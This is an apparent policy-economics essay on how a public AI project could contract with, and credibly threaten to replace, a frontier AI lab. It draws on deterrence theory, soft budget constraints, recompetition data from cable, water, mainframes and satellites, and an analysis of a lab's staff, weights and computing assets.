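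The political scientist Frank Zagare draws a similar distinction for threats between states in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*. He calls a threat credible if it is rational to carry out, and capable if it hurts. In one of his games, a challenger can make a demand, a defender can resist, and the challenger then either backs down or holds firm. A challenger that prefers a fight to the status quo makes the demand even though it knows the defender will resist. Zagare concludes that deterrence always fails when the threat does not hurt, and may fail even when it does.

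A government contract can be a small part of a lab's revenue, as it was in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (Axios, February 2026) put the contract at up to $200 million and the company's annual revenue at $14 billion, so even the full amount was only about 1.4 per cent of one year's revenue. Officials also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would require the Pentagon's other contractors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's model, Claude, in their work. That would have put far more of the company's revenue at risk than losing the contract.

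A project on the scale Belfield imagines would be a much larger customer. If it spent tens of billions of dollars a year through one lab, losing the contract could threaten the lab's survival. But the project would also have a great deal of work to move, which would make a threat to terminate harder to carry out.

Adding heavy penalties to a termination clause would be useless if invoking it would always leave the project worse off. Muthoo gives an example of a severe punishment that isn't credible. Jake steals a million dollars, and a corrupt policeman catches him. They agree on a bribe of half a million, however harsh the legal penalty, because Jake knows that the policeman would get nothing by reporting him.

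The lab's threats have to pass the same tests. At the original price of 75, a lab with no other customers makes 15 from the contract and would lose that 15 by walking out. While the contract lasts, the project can therefore refuse to pay more and expect the lab to keep working, even if dismissing the lab would leave the project worse off. Zagare's models include a case like this, in which neither side has a credible threat and the existing arrangement survives because the challenger knows it would have to back down. Once the lab could earn 20 elsewhere, it would do better by leaving than by staying at 75. A project may therefore feel secure for years because its lab has no other customers, then lose that security when the lab's commercial business grows.

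### Why the project may not keep its promise

Announcing in advance that it will dismiss the lab if the price goes above 90 would not help the project. If the lab asks for 110 anyway, paying leaves the project with 90 and dismissal leaves it with 80, so it pays. The lab can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the announcement. A threat to dismiss the lab at 130 would be credible, because paying would leave the project with only 70, but it would not stop the lab from charging 110.

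Game theorists call the underlying test subgame perfection. A plan passes if every step would still be the party's best choice when the time came to take it, including steps the party expects never to need. Applying the test means working backwards from the last decision, as the lab does here. Zagare traces the requirement to a 1975 article by the economist Reinhard Selten.

Governments have long struggled to make credible threats to cut off funding. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described in 1979 and 1980 how firms in socialist economies ignored losses because they knew that the state would cover them. He called this a soft budget constraint. Most explanations were political, such as governments' desire to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a soft budget constraint could arise even when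 the lender only wants to make money.

In their model, a bank lends to entrepreneurs without knowing whose projects are good. A good project needs one unit of capital and finishes after one period. A poor project needs a second unit and a second period, and produces nothing if the bank stops halfway. Suppose a finished poor project returns 1.5. It costs 2, so the bank would never knowingly have funded it. But after the first period, stopping loses the whole first unit, while lending a second brings back 1.5 and reduces the total loss to 0.5, so the bank lends again. Poor entrepreneurs foresee this and apply for loans, because they benefit personally from completing a project.

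A clause forbidding the second loan would not help, because the bank and the entrepreneur would both want to cancel the clause when the time came. Dewatripont and Maskin add that even the threat of jail may not be very credible if the lender needs the entrepreneur to finish the work. They also argue that the problem gets worse when the central lender cares about the benefit to society instead of profit, which is discouraging for a public project.

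A training run that goes over budget would put an AI project in the bank's position. Suppose the lab has spent its whole budget and asks for another 40 to finish a model that will be worth 60, and the unfinished model is worth nothing. The project should pay, even if it would never have started the run had it known the full cost. A lab that expects this has less reason to give an honest estimate at the start or to control its costs afterwards.

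Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the money among several lenders. If the first bank has only one unit to lend, a second bank must provide the rest. The first bank then shares the benefit of supervising the project, so it supervises less closely and a poor project returns less. If the return falls from 1.5 to, say, 0.9, a second unit is no longer worth lending, and poor entrepreneurs stop applying. But small lenders also turn away excellent projects that take a long time to pay off.

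An international AI project would have several funders, and requiring each of them to approve extra money might make a threat to refuse it more believable. But the parallel is loose, because the governments could supervise the lab jointly and would all want to avoid losing what they had already spent. Such a rule also seems poorly suited to frontier AI because it penalises slow returns.

American politicians have been making a broader promise of this kind, that the state will not rescue AI companies. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout after OpenAI's finance chief discussed how the company might fund itself. His reason, quoted in Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says ‘no federal bailout for AI’* (2025), was that the country had at least five major frontier companies and "If one fails, others will take its place." If that is true, letting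 a lab fail would do the government little harm and the promise is easy to believe, though it is harder to believe when the lab is halfway through the government's own project.

Despite the promise, US senator Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, appealed to Congress in November 2026 for a clear statement that taxpayers would not save the industry. Schiff suspected that companies and investors were counting on a rescue like that of 2008. Public ownership might also give the government a new reason to provide one. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported that Trump had hinted at support for public stakes in the leading AI companies, an idea that Sacks, by then out of office, opposed. A government that owned part of its contractor would lose money as a shareholder if it dismissed the firm.

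### What can make a costly threat believable

The analysis so far assumes that the project cares only about the current work. If it also benefits from punishing the lab, that benefit is added to the left-hand side of the condition and lowers the lab's ceiling by the same amount. A benefit of 15 would lower the ceiling from 120 to 105. A lab that asked for 110 would then lose the contract, even though dismissing it would leave the project with less useful work for its money.

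Dealings with other contractors are one source of such a benefit. If dismissing one lab makes three others each ask for 5 less, the project gains 15. Some people on the government's side of the Anthropic dispute seem to have reasoned this way. The Pentagon wanted all its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models, and it was negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI at the same time. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported an acknowledgement that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for those talks.

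Reputation works best for a buyer with many suppliers. The Pentagon will negotiate with thousands of companies after any one dispute, while the reputation of a project that employs a single lab matters to far fewer companies, mainly the labs that might bid to replace that lab. If they wrongly conclude that the project dismisses contractors unpredictably, they will ask for more money to cover the risk, and the benefit of 15 could shrink or become a loss.

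A project can also arrange to be worse off if it gives in. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) analyses bargaining as a contest in which each side considers the expectations its actions will create. Muthoo quotes one of Schelling's examples, in which union leaders persuade their members that the company can pay $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would accept much less. The leaders would then lose their jobs if they settled for $1.60, and the company knows it. A minister who told parliament that no lab would ever get more than 105 would be using the same tactic.

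Muthoo points out that a public commitment works only if backing down would hurt the side that made it, and that the tactic is risky when both sides use it. Two governments that have each promised their voters the same piece of land may fail to reach a settlement that would benefit both. A minister who has publicly ruled out paying more than 105 and a lab whose chief executive has publicly ruled out accepting less than 110 could end their contract, even though the project would rather pay 110 than switch and the lab would rather take 105 than leave.

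Political anger can have the same effect without any planning. A senior Pentagon official told Axios that separating from Anthropic would be extremely painful, but that the department would "make sure they pay a price". Another source said that senior defence officials had been frustrated with the company for some time and welcomed a public fight. People with these motives may carry out a threat even when the termination condition is not met.

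Anger isn't always enough to end a contract, though. The president's quarrel with Musk was at least as public, but SpaceX kept most of its contracts because the government had too few alternatives. A senior official described Anthropic's competitors' models as "just behind" for specialised government uses, so political motives probably had a smaller loss to outweigh.

A project that hopes to improve a lab's safety work should be wary of relying on this kind of credibility. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic because the company wanted to keep limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that fire without human involvement. A lab that sees officials ready to dismiss a contractor for insisting on such limits will believe they can carry out a threat, but it may decide to keep its contract by becoming more compliant rather than more careful.

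## Do incumbents usually win recompetitions, and do they exploit it?

In most industries with data on renewals, buyers seldom replace their contractors, which is what we would expect if replacement costs as much as the theory suggests. But a high renewal rate does not by itself show that buyers are trapped. A town that gives the same company its water contract for the third time may have no real alternative, or it may have a good company that cuts its price whenever the contract expires. The terms of the renewed contracts help distinguish these cases.

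### How often incumbents win

The counts come from different kinds of records. Crocker and Masten report the economist Mark Zupan's national tally of American cable franchises. Eaufrance's *Observatoire loi Sapin* (2018) and Colon, Bonnet and colleagues (2024) give results from a French observatory's surveys of towns about their water and sewerage contracts. In *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, Greenstein (1990) reconstructed a decade of mainframe purchases by comparing successive inventories of US federal offices. In an MIT master's thesis, Scearce (2007) collected the results of competitions to build follow-on satellites for the US government.

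| Setting | Period | Sample | Share the incumbent kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cable television | To the late 1980s | 3,516 communities | 99.8% (all but 7) | Crocker and Masten |
| French water and sewerage | 1998–2015 | Yearly surveys | 79–92%, depending on the year | Eaufrance |
| French water and sewerage | 2020 | 55 services | 71% | Colon and colleagues |
| Federal offices with only IBM mainframes | 1972–83 | About 310 purchases | 56% | Greenstein |
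| US government satellites | To 2007 | Follow-on competitions | Little more than 10% | Scearce |

Cable television is an extreme case of incumbents winning. New York approved all 370 renewal requests that operators made there through 1984, so Oakland was not unusual in keeping an operator it had quarrelled with. Zupan's tally suggests that challengers could not bid on equal terms, but it does not separate contested renewals from uncontested ones. A city that never looked for another operator therefore counts the same as one that looked and preferred the incumbent.

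The French figures are more informative because a 1993 law, the loi Sapin, made towns advertise their water contracts and hold a new competition when the old ones ended, a requirement that later legislation kept. Incumbents have still won about 86 per cent of the time over the long run. The 71 per cent for 2020 is the lowest rate on record, after 75 per cent in 2019. Colon and colleagues suggest that a reorganisation of local government may explain it, since companies could bid for newly enlarged territories. But the 2020 figure is uncertain, because towns launched 292 procedures that year and only 55 services gave usable answers on this point. Even in a random sample of that size, chance could move the rate by about 12 percentage points in either direction. AgroParisTech's *Enquête sur les procédures de délégation de service public lancées en 2021* (2022) put the next year's rate at 85 per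 cent, close to the long-run average.

The US Department of Energy's research laboratories are a closer parallel to a public AI project, because outside organisations run them to do advanced research for the state. It is often unclear whether their contracts will be opened to competition. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told a House subcommittee in July 2003 that the department had held competitions for 6 of its 16 laboratory contracts. It had never done so for the other 10, and some of those contractors had been in place since the 1940s. The department held competitions mainly when the contractor was a for-profit company, when the laboratory's mission changed or when performance was unsatisfactory. To extend a contract without competition, officials had to convince the Secretary of Energy that competition would not be in the government's best interests.

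That count is now more than twenty years old. The department had just decided to compete two of the ten, including Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory that the University of California had run since 1943, because it had concerns about the university's performance there. The university won in 2005 as part of a new company with the engineering firm Bechtel and others, and in 2018 it was again on the winning team, with different partners. Whether the incumbent kept Los Alamos depends on whether one counts the university or the company as the incumbent. Anyone calculating a renewal rate for the laboratories would have to settle several such cases. GAO also warned that competition alone does not ensure better performance.

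Incumbents are often said to win 70 to 80 per cent of recompetitions for US federal contracts in general. The Space Review's *Fixing the curse of incumbency*, an opinion essay about space contracting, gives some reason to doubt this. It found no agreed rate or compiled data, only estimates ranging from 10 to 50 per cent. A consulting firm claimed that incumbents were winning about as often as firms bidding for new business, typically around 30 per cent of the time. These estimates are no better documented than the claim they contradict. A public project should not plan around the 70 to 80 per cent figure, because it is an industry claim with no named dataset behind it.

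### Old equipment and new designs

Scearce found that incumbent satellite makers lost almost 90 per cent of follow-on competitions, even though the work requires deep technical skill and costly facilities and the incumbents had strong intellectual property. The pattern held at NASA, the weather and ocean agency NOAA, the Air Force and the Navy. The winners were other established aerospace companies. The Space Review cites a 2003 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, in which incumbents had lost more than 90 per cent of recent competitions for space hardware. The two counts probably cover many of the same competitions, so they don't independently confirm each other.

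Scearce argues that challengers won with new architectures, meaning new ways of fitting a satellite's parts together, and that their managers encouraged such innovation. Challengers were also more optimistic about what they could deliver, so they bid more aggressively. The Space Review adds that an incumbent has the disadvantage of an experienced and therefore expensive team. Evaluators also have a record of every mistake it has made, and if it proposes a radical improvement, they wonder why it has not made the improvement already. In these competitions, the incumbent's known faults seem to have counted against it, although Williamson thought that officials might reasonably prefer a contractor whose faults they knew.

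Incumbency may protect the operation of existing assets better than the design of new ones, which could explain the gap between satellites and water. A new water company has to take over pipes and pumps that another firm has run for years. The builder of a new satellite starts with a fresh design in its own factory, and the old satellites can stay in orbit under their existing arrangements. The comparison only suggests this explanation, because the industries differ in many other ways, including the number of capable bidders and how officials tend to choose among them.

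Greenstein's study of mainframes allows a closer test, because IBM was an incumbent with both private and federal buyers. Surveys in private industry typically found that about 90 per cent of IBM's customers bought from it again, compared with 56 per cent of the federal offices that had used only IBM. Many people blamed politics for the difference. Congressman Jack Brooks, who came to chair the committee that oversaw government computing, had a reputation for delaying purchases from IBM.

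Greenstein attributed much of this to IBM's own products. Federal offices had bought many IBM 1400-series machines in the early 1960s, and these had only limited upgrade paths to the 360 and 370 machines IBM sold in the 1970s. An office with a 1400 therefore faced a difficult conversion even if it stayed with IBM.

Greenstein used 559 purchases to estimate how much a vendor gained from already having a system on site. His estimate implies that, other things equal, a vendor other than IBM had about 17 times higher odds of winning the next purchase if it already had a system there. IBM gained nearly as much from having a 360 or 370 on site, but essentially nothing from a system that predated the 360. How much an office had invested in its old equipment made little difference. That would make sense if the main obstacle to switching was a one-off cost, such as learning a new operating system,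 but Greenstein could not rule out other explanations.

A frontier AI contract contains both kinds of work. The incumbent should be most vulnerable when competing to develop a new model, because each model is partly a fresh design and the leading rival labs have their own researchers, software and computers, as the rival aerospace companies did. Running the project's computing cluster, serving the models already in use and monitoring them for dangerous behaviour are more like running a water network, because a successor would have to take over systems it did not build.

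The parallel with satellites weakens if each model helps to build the next, because a satellite in orbit doesn't help its manufacturer in a comparable way. According to jhallard, good coding models speed up the work of the lab that made them. An incumbent lab could therefore carry its advantage from one generation to the next, as IBM did when its new machines were compatible with the old ones. A project would still find it easier to switch contractors between generations than halfway through a training run. Belfield's partnership, which would buy new chips and train again every year or two, could hold its recompetitions just before each purchase.

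High turnover also causes delays and expense. An essay in The Space Review describes a case from the 1990s in which the government replaced a long-standing space contractor with one that was unprepared, then spent billions before returning to the original team. It adds that each new generation of GPS satellites brought a new contractor team, with its own learning curve, delays and expense. A 2006 review of defence purchasing called it a "conspiracy of hope" when bidders promise unrealistic costs and performance and officials reward them for it. The essay argues that the government should treat good incumbents better, and it does not systematically compare costs. Even so, the warning applies strongly to AI, because officials would find it very hard to check a challenger's promises about a model that nobody has trained yet.

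### What incumbents do with their advantage

Cable franchises provide a fairly direct test of whether incumbents exploit renewal. Zupan compared 59 renewed franchises with 66 that other cities awarded for the first time in the same period. If incumbents used their near-certainty of renewal to extract better terms, the renewed contracts should have been worse for the cities. According to Crocker and Masten, only two of the six terms Zupan examined differed significantly: the number of channels and the price of the leading pay tier. Renewal also let cities update old franchises, whose terms had typically fallen behind the market by the time they expired. A comparison of 125 contracts could miss moderate differences in the other four terms, but it should have detected large-scale exploitation.

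Zupan attributed the operators' restraint to their concern for their reputations, to penalty clauses, to the cities' bargaining power and to the risk that a city would take over the service. A public AI project could easily write penalty clauses, but it would have more trouble threatening to take over the work, because it would have hired the lab to do what it could not do alone.

Prager (1990), in *Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets*, surveyed local officials in 221 communities about whether cable operators kept the promises that had won them their franchises. More than a fifth of the communities reported major disputes, construction delays, mediocre or poor service, or other problems. She concluded that competition for franchises led to some opportunism, but not severe opportunism. In an earlier study of 92 Massachusetts communities between 1973 and 1981, she had reached a "quite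 favorable" verdict on franchise bidding. Crocker and Masten point out that nobody can say whether the survey results are good or bad without knowing how the same communities would have fared under regulation.

Prager also found that officials were more satisfied with operators that ran more than twenty systems, which she took as a sign that a firm had a reputation to protect. Officials were less satisfied where the city had awarded the franchise competitively, possibly because firms promise more than they can deliver when they compete, as seems to have happened with satellites. An AI lab with many government customers might therefore behave better than one with a single public contract, and a fiercely contested award might make later disappointment more likely.

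Under French water contracts, one part of a customer's bill pays the operator and another goes to the town, mainly for investment in the network. Eaufrance reports that the operator's part regularly fell at renewal between 1998 and 2015, often by more than 20 per cent after 2009. Incumbents kept most of their contracts in those years, so many must have accepted lower prices to do so.

In *Contract Renewals, Prices and Deprivatizations*, Mayol and Saussier (2021) found a much smaller effect. They followed more than 3,700 privately run services between 2008 and 2018 and estimated that renewal lowered the operator's part of the water bill by about 3 per cent, or a little over €4 on 120 cubic metres. Towns raised their own part by nearly €3, so the total bill hardly changed.

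These estimates probably differ partly because the observatory weights its averages by volume of water, which gives large towns more influence, while Mayol and Saussier's estimate is not weighted by volume. In the observatory's 2020 sample, services with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants were 60 per cent of the total but supplied only 8 per cent of the water. The large reductions may therefore have gone mainly to large towns.

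Chong, Saussier and Silverman (2015), in *Water under the Bridge*, found a similar divide. Towns with fewer than 10,000 residents paid private operators significantly more than comparable towns paid for publicly run water, and an excessive price did not affect whether they renewed the contract. Larger towns paid no such premium and were significantly less likely to renew an operator that overcharged. Chong and his colleagues conclude that small towns are less able to discipline their operators because their outside options are weaker.

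The number of bidders may be part of the reason. AgroParisTech (2022) reported that in the 2016 competitions, services with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants received fewer bids, and their drinking-water prices rose in the new contracts. In the 2020 data of Colon and colleagues, the operator's price did not change on average when a town received one bid, even though these towns had been paying more than the others. It fell by 4.7 per cent with two bids, 5.6 per cent with three and 9 per cent with four or more. Only nine services were in the last group, and other differences between the towns could account for some of the pattern.

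A public AI project would have far more money than any French town, but it might have as few bidders to choose from as a small town does. Large French towns still seem able to discipline their contractors, even though three companies, Veolia, Suez and Saur, held 98 per cent by revenue of the private contracts up for renewal in 2020. A public AI project might therefore be able to do the same with only three or four frontier labs bidding, provided that more than one of them really wanted the contract.

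Large towns can also consider running their own water service, whereas an AI project could not easily take over frontier research. Mayol and Saussier found that towns that kept a larger share of the water price were more likely to switch to public management when a contract ended. They interpret this as a sign that towns that keep more responsibilities also keep the knowledge they need to leave. An AI project with its own engineers and evaluators might likewise find it easier to replace its lab, even if it never intended to train a model itself.

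Stronger evidence that incumbents exploit their position comes from *Does identity matter?* (Jardine, 2025), a study of contracts between French towns and the country's largest parking operator. Jardine found that repeated dealings strengthened the operator's bargaining power and helped it obtain extra gains through renegotiation, although long relationships can build trust as well as dependence.

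This result makes Zupan's comparison less reassuring. A firm can offer good terms to win a recompetition and recover the money later through contract amendments, which a study of terms at signing would miss. Jardine's evidence comes from one operator in one industry, so it does not show how common the practice is. An AI contract would offer many opportunities for it, because the project would almost certainly have to amend its plans as the technology changed.

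Studies of price also provide little evidence about quality. Colon and colleagues state that the observatory cannot measure changes in the quality of the water service. New French contracts usually set performance targets with penalties, which should protect towns from a decline, but only if officials check the results and apply the penalties. An AI lab that accepted a lower price and then cut back on security would look like a well-disciplined contractor in price data.

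### Why a good contractor also wins

The small number of bidders is enough to explain some renewals. Of 59 French services in 2020, 15 received one bid, 25 received two, 10 received three and 9 received four or more. If the incumbent always bid and each town drew the winner by lot, incumbents would win all 15 of the single-bid contests, half of the 25, a third of the 10 and about a quarter of the 9, or 56 per cent overall. They actually kept 71 per cent. At the usual renewal rate of around 86 per cent, with a similar number of bids, the gap would be about twice as large.

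The calculation probably understates the incumbent's advantage, because rivals may not bid when they expect to lose. Bidding is expensive, and companies told the French observatory that more demanding specifications may have discouraged applicants. Of the towns that answered a question about compensating bidders, only three had done so, paying about €13,000 on average. A project on the scale Belfield describes could afford to pay several labs to prepare serious bids, and a second bid might save it many times that expense.

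Merit can explain some of the remaining gap. If the original competition picked the best firm, that firm will often still be the best when the contract expires, and it will have learned how to serve this buyer. Greenstein could not separate merit from the cost of switching. An office might have bought from the same computer company again to avoid converting to another system, or because it liked the company's machines.

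The way researchers select their cases also raises the rates. The French observatory leaves out towns that ended private management altogether, which presumably include some of the least satisfied customers. Returning to public management is a serious option, since 48 per cent of the 46 services that answered the question in 2020 had studied it. Crocker and Masten raise a related problem with the cable studies. Cities probably use franchise bidding for cable because it works tolerably well there, so a favourable record in cable does not show that it would work for a more difficult service.

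A credible threat to replace an operator can produce a high renewal rate, because an operator that expects to be dismissed for overcharging will keep its price down and the town will have no reason to dismiss it. This may explain why French and Spanish evidence seem to conflict. In *Contract Renewal in Urban Water Services, Incumbent Advantage, and Market Concentration*, Albalate, Bel and colleagues (2022) examined 215 Spanish water tenders between 2008 and 2019. Their estimates suggest that larger municipalities are more likely to renew with the incumbent, whereas Chong and colleagues found that larger French towns are more willing to drop an operator that overcharges. Both findings could be true if operators treat large towns well enough that the towns seldom want to leave.

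Some of the Spanish results reflect less well on incumbents. Renewal was more likely where a well-established political party had wide discretion, and less likely where there were more bidders and more transparent procedures. The incumbent's size made no difference. Albalate and colleagues also cite research on German railways, where negotiating with the incumbent was associated with higher prices than holding an open auction.

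Jardine tested the political explanation in another way, using French municipal purchasing from 2015 to 2023. A new mayor should have fewer ties to existing suppliers. There was some evidence that purchasing results were better in towns where a close election changed the mayor. A comparison using mayors who died in office was inconclusive, perhaps because there were few of them. If personal ties keep contractors in place, a project could rotate the officials who manage its lab, though it would lose some of their knowledge of the work each time.

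### Should the rules favour the challenger?

A buyer can also adjust the competition to offset the incumbent's advantage. US officials argued about how to do this when they bought mainframes. As Greenstein explains, they usually estimated the cost of converting an office's software to an incompatible system and added it to the challenger's bid. They preferred not to let challengers make the estimate, because the firm that most underestimated the work would tend to win. Agencies believed that leaving out conversion costs led to "unnecessary switching", while critics replied that counting them too readily restricted competition.

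A buyer might deliberately ignore a real cost to get a lower price, as in the invented example of the project and its lab. Switching would cost the project 20 and delay would cost it 25, so the incumbent can bid up to 120 and still win. If the rules forbid officials to count either cost against the rival, the incumbent must bid no more than 75 to win. The incumbent keeps the work in both cases, but the project pays up to 45 less when the costs are ignored.

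But officials do not know the incumbent's true costs. If its work costs 90 instead of 60, it cannot afford to bid 75, so the rival wins. The project then has to bear the 45 for switching and delay and keeps at most 80, even though the incumbent's work was worth 200, or 110 more than it cost. A compromise would be to count the 20 for switching and ignore the 25 for delay. The incumbent could then bid up to 95, enough to win whether its costs are 60 or 90, and the project would keep at least 105.

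Luís Cabral and Shane Greenstein analysed this trade-off in 1990. A buyer that commits to ignoring some of the cost of switching can get lower bids from the incumbent, but it will sometimes make a switch that wastes money. In the satellite competitions, evaluators may have gone too far. Evaluators who give experience almost no weight will often replace a capable incumbent with a challenger that has underestimated the job.

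A rule like this works only if officials cannot abandon it after seeing the bids. Otherwise the incumbent can bid 110 and expect officials to accept, just as it could ignore an announced price limit.

The US government partly dealt with this problem by involving a second agency. The Brooks Act of 1965 let the General Services Administration closely control how other agencies bought computers. Its procedures reportedly put more weight on price and less on conversion costs, future support and other hard-to-measure benefits. The agency buying the computer had different priorities, since a better machine would improve its own working conditions. But the overseers had too few staff to supervise every purchase, and Greenstein concluded that they probably had little influence on most choices of vendor. An AI project could have bids evaluated by people who do not work with the incumbent lab every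 day, but they would need enough expertise to resist the lab's warnings about the cost of leaving.

How far the buyer should favour the challenger also depends on whether a successor would inherit the incumbent's investments, as Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole argued in 1988. If the investments are useful only to the incumbent, it enters the next competition with a cost advantage that it can turn into profit, and the buyer should favour the challenger. If they pass to the successor, the buyer should favour the incumbent, which otherwise has too little reason to invest because a rival may get the benefit.

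A public AI project could make its lab easier to replace by requiring it to hand over its weights, software and training methods at the end of the contract. But the lab might then invest less in them unless the project promised it some preference at renewal, and that promise would weaken the threat to replace it.

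## Which assets of a frontier AI lab are hard to replace?

A lab can copy its weights and software to a successor because they are files, but it cannot hand over its researchers and may not own the computers it uses. A handover clause therefore covers only part of what a project would lose by dismissing its lab.

The project depends on the lab for any asset whose substitutes are scarce or slow to arrive, while the lab depends on the project if an asset would earn little elsewhere. The table gives rough judgements of both kinds of dependence for a project whose lab holds all the assets.

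| Asset | Could the project buy a substitute? | Likely delay | Value to the lab without the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Only by hiring another lab or persuading the same people to move | Days if a team moves together, years to build a new one | High, because rivals want them |
| Weights | Yes, from another leading lab | Days for access, months for adaptation | Almost unchanged |
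| Computers | Yes, but large clusters are scarce | Months to years | High, unless the project was the only large customer |
| Unwritten know-how | Only in the form of another lab's methods | Months with an experienced lab, years without one | High, as long as rivals do not learn it |
| Security accreditation | No, a successor needs its own | Months, sometimes more than a year | Some, with other government customers |
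| Project-specific tuning, code and safety evidence | No, a successor must redo much of it | Months | Little |

### Staff

*A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1994) studies an entrepreneur who borrows money for a business that needs the entrepreneur's own skills. If the entrepreneur breaks the contract or walks out, the investor can do no more than take the physical assets, such as machines. Economists call human capital inalienable because nobody can take over another person's skills and knowledge.

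In an example from Hart and Moore's 1991 draft, a business earns 10 in each of two periods with the entrepreneur and nothing without. The entrepreneur promises to pay the investor 8 each period and keep 2 as a wage. The entrepreneur keeps this promise in the first period, because refusing to pay once the money had come in would mean losing all 10. But before the second period starts, the entrepreneur can threaten to quit. The investor would then own equipment that earns nothing, so the two renegotiate and the entrepreneur's wage rises from 2 to 5.

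The investor already gets 5, so a replacement helps only if hiring the replacement would leave the investor more than that. If someone else could run the equipment and leave the investor 7 after wages, the investor would refuse less than 7, and the first entrepreneur's wage would fall to 3. A replacement who would leave the investor only 4 would make no difference.

A public AI project would be in a weaker position than the investor in Hart and Moore's model. Hart and Moore assume that the entrepreneur can earn nothing without the equipment, but leading AI researchers can find well-paid work elsewhere. The investor also gets the equipment when the entrepreneur leaves, whereas a public project would get neither the computers nor the weights if the lab held them. Public ownership of these assets could fix the second weakness but not the first. The project would also be unwise to pay for several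 years of work in advance, because the people doing the work could ask for more after being paid.

Buying shares in the lab would not solve the problem. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public share sale, a company belonging to Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, so an outside buyer could not outvote them. Even full control of a lab may be worth little if the staff object to how the new owner uses it.

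A frontier lab's staff can threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's did after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed their decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* quoted the letter's claim that Microsoft had promised positions for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter although he had been one of the directors who removed Altman. Altman was back in his job within days.

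The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but using it nearly left the company without staff. A public project that dismissed a lab against the wishes of its researchers could likewise find few people able to do the work, even if it was free to award the contract to someone else. But signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and nobody knows how many of the 747 signatories would have left, or how well they would have worked at Microsoft.

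The episode is also mildly encouraging for a project that wants to hire its contractor's people directly. Williamson worried that a challenger would recruit a few individuals and lose what they could do as a team. At OpenAI, almost the whole team was ready to move together after one weekend, to an employer with plenty of money and computers. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones 2023) reported that the head of Salesforce was pursuing the staff too. A project might also be able to recruit a whole team if the researchers sided with it against their employer. But it would be rash to count on this, because many researchers chose their lab for its leaders or its mission, and the OpenAI staff were following their chief executive.

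### Weights

Substitutes for finished models are easy to find. In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Three weeks earlier, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had been first. Google fell to third even though Neon is slightly better than Carbon.

Epoch AI's index showed similar results in October, with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sharing first place, while Gemini 4 Argon had caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A project that only wanted access to a leading model could replace Anthropic, OpenAI or Google in days and lose little capability. Open-weight models are a weaker fallback for some public purposes. In cybersecurity, the best of them scored about the same as the top closed models from six or seven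 months earlier, a longer lag than Epoch AI's four-month average for general capability.

These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading labs have stronger models that they have not released. A rival that seems a few weeks behind could be much further behind, or ahead. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place while only selected users had access to it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Officials choosing a successor would care about those abilities more than most others.

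Losing the project would hardly affect the value of the lab's general-purpose weights. The lab can sell access to one model to thousands of customers at once, so it doesn't need to find a new buyer for the copy the project was using. But if the project paid for a model on condition that nobody else could use it, the lab could earn nothing from those weights elsewhere until the project lifted the condition.

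A project with its own copy of the weights could keep using the old model while it looked for another contractor. That would reduce the harm from a gap in service, but it would not replace the organisation that was going to train the next model.

### Computers

The lab may control the computers without owning them. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Between May and October 2026, it also signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029. The three cloud companies compete with Anthropic in AI, have invested in it and buy its models. Anthropic warns that they might put their own computing needs first, and might learn about its plans from the computing power it rents.

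Anthropic has started a programme called Anthropic Direct to reduce this dependence. Forlini describes it as setting up its own data centres, but partners will secure the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computers for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion. A project that hired such a lab would therefore depend on the lab's suppliers, which would not be party to its contract. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that either side could cancel one SpaceX agreement, priced at $1.25 billion a month, on 90 days' notice.

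Leasing could help a project because a successor could in principle rent the same machines from the cloud company that owns them. The project would need the cloud company's agreement and a way to end the old lease. Otherwise, it might have to wait for the departing lab to give up the capacity voluntarily, which a lab with commercial customers has little reason to do. The owner of the machines could also be a candidate for the contract, as Google might be if the project dismissed Anthropic.

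The machines are general-purpose, but the successor would still have to make its software run well on them, and some of the skill this takes belongs to the incumbent lab. Anthropic, for example, spreads its work across Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as chips from Nvidia and AMD, using scheduling software that took "years of significant investment to build". A lab that had trained its models mainly on one kind of chip could not immediately use such a mixture as efficiently.

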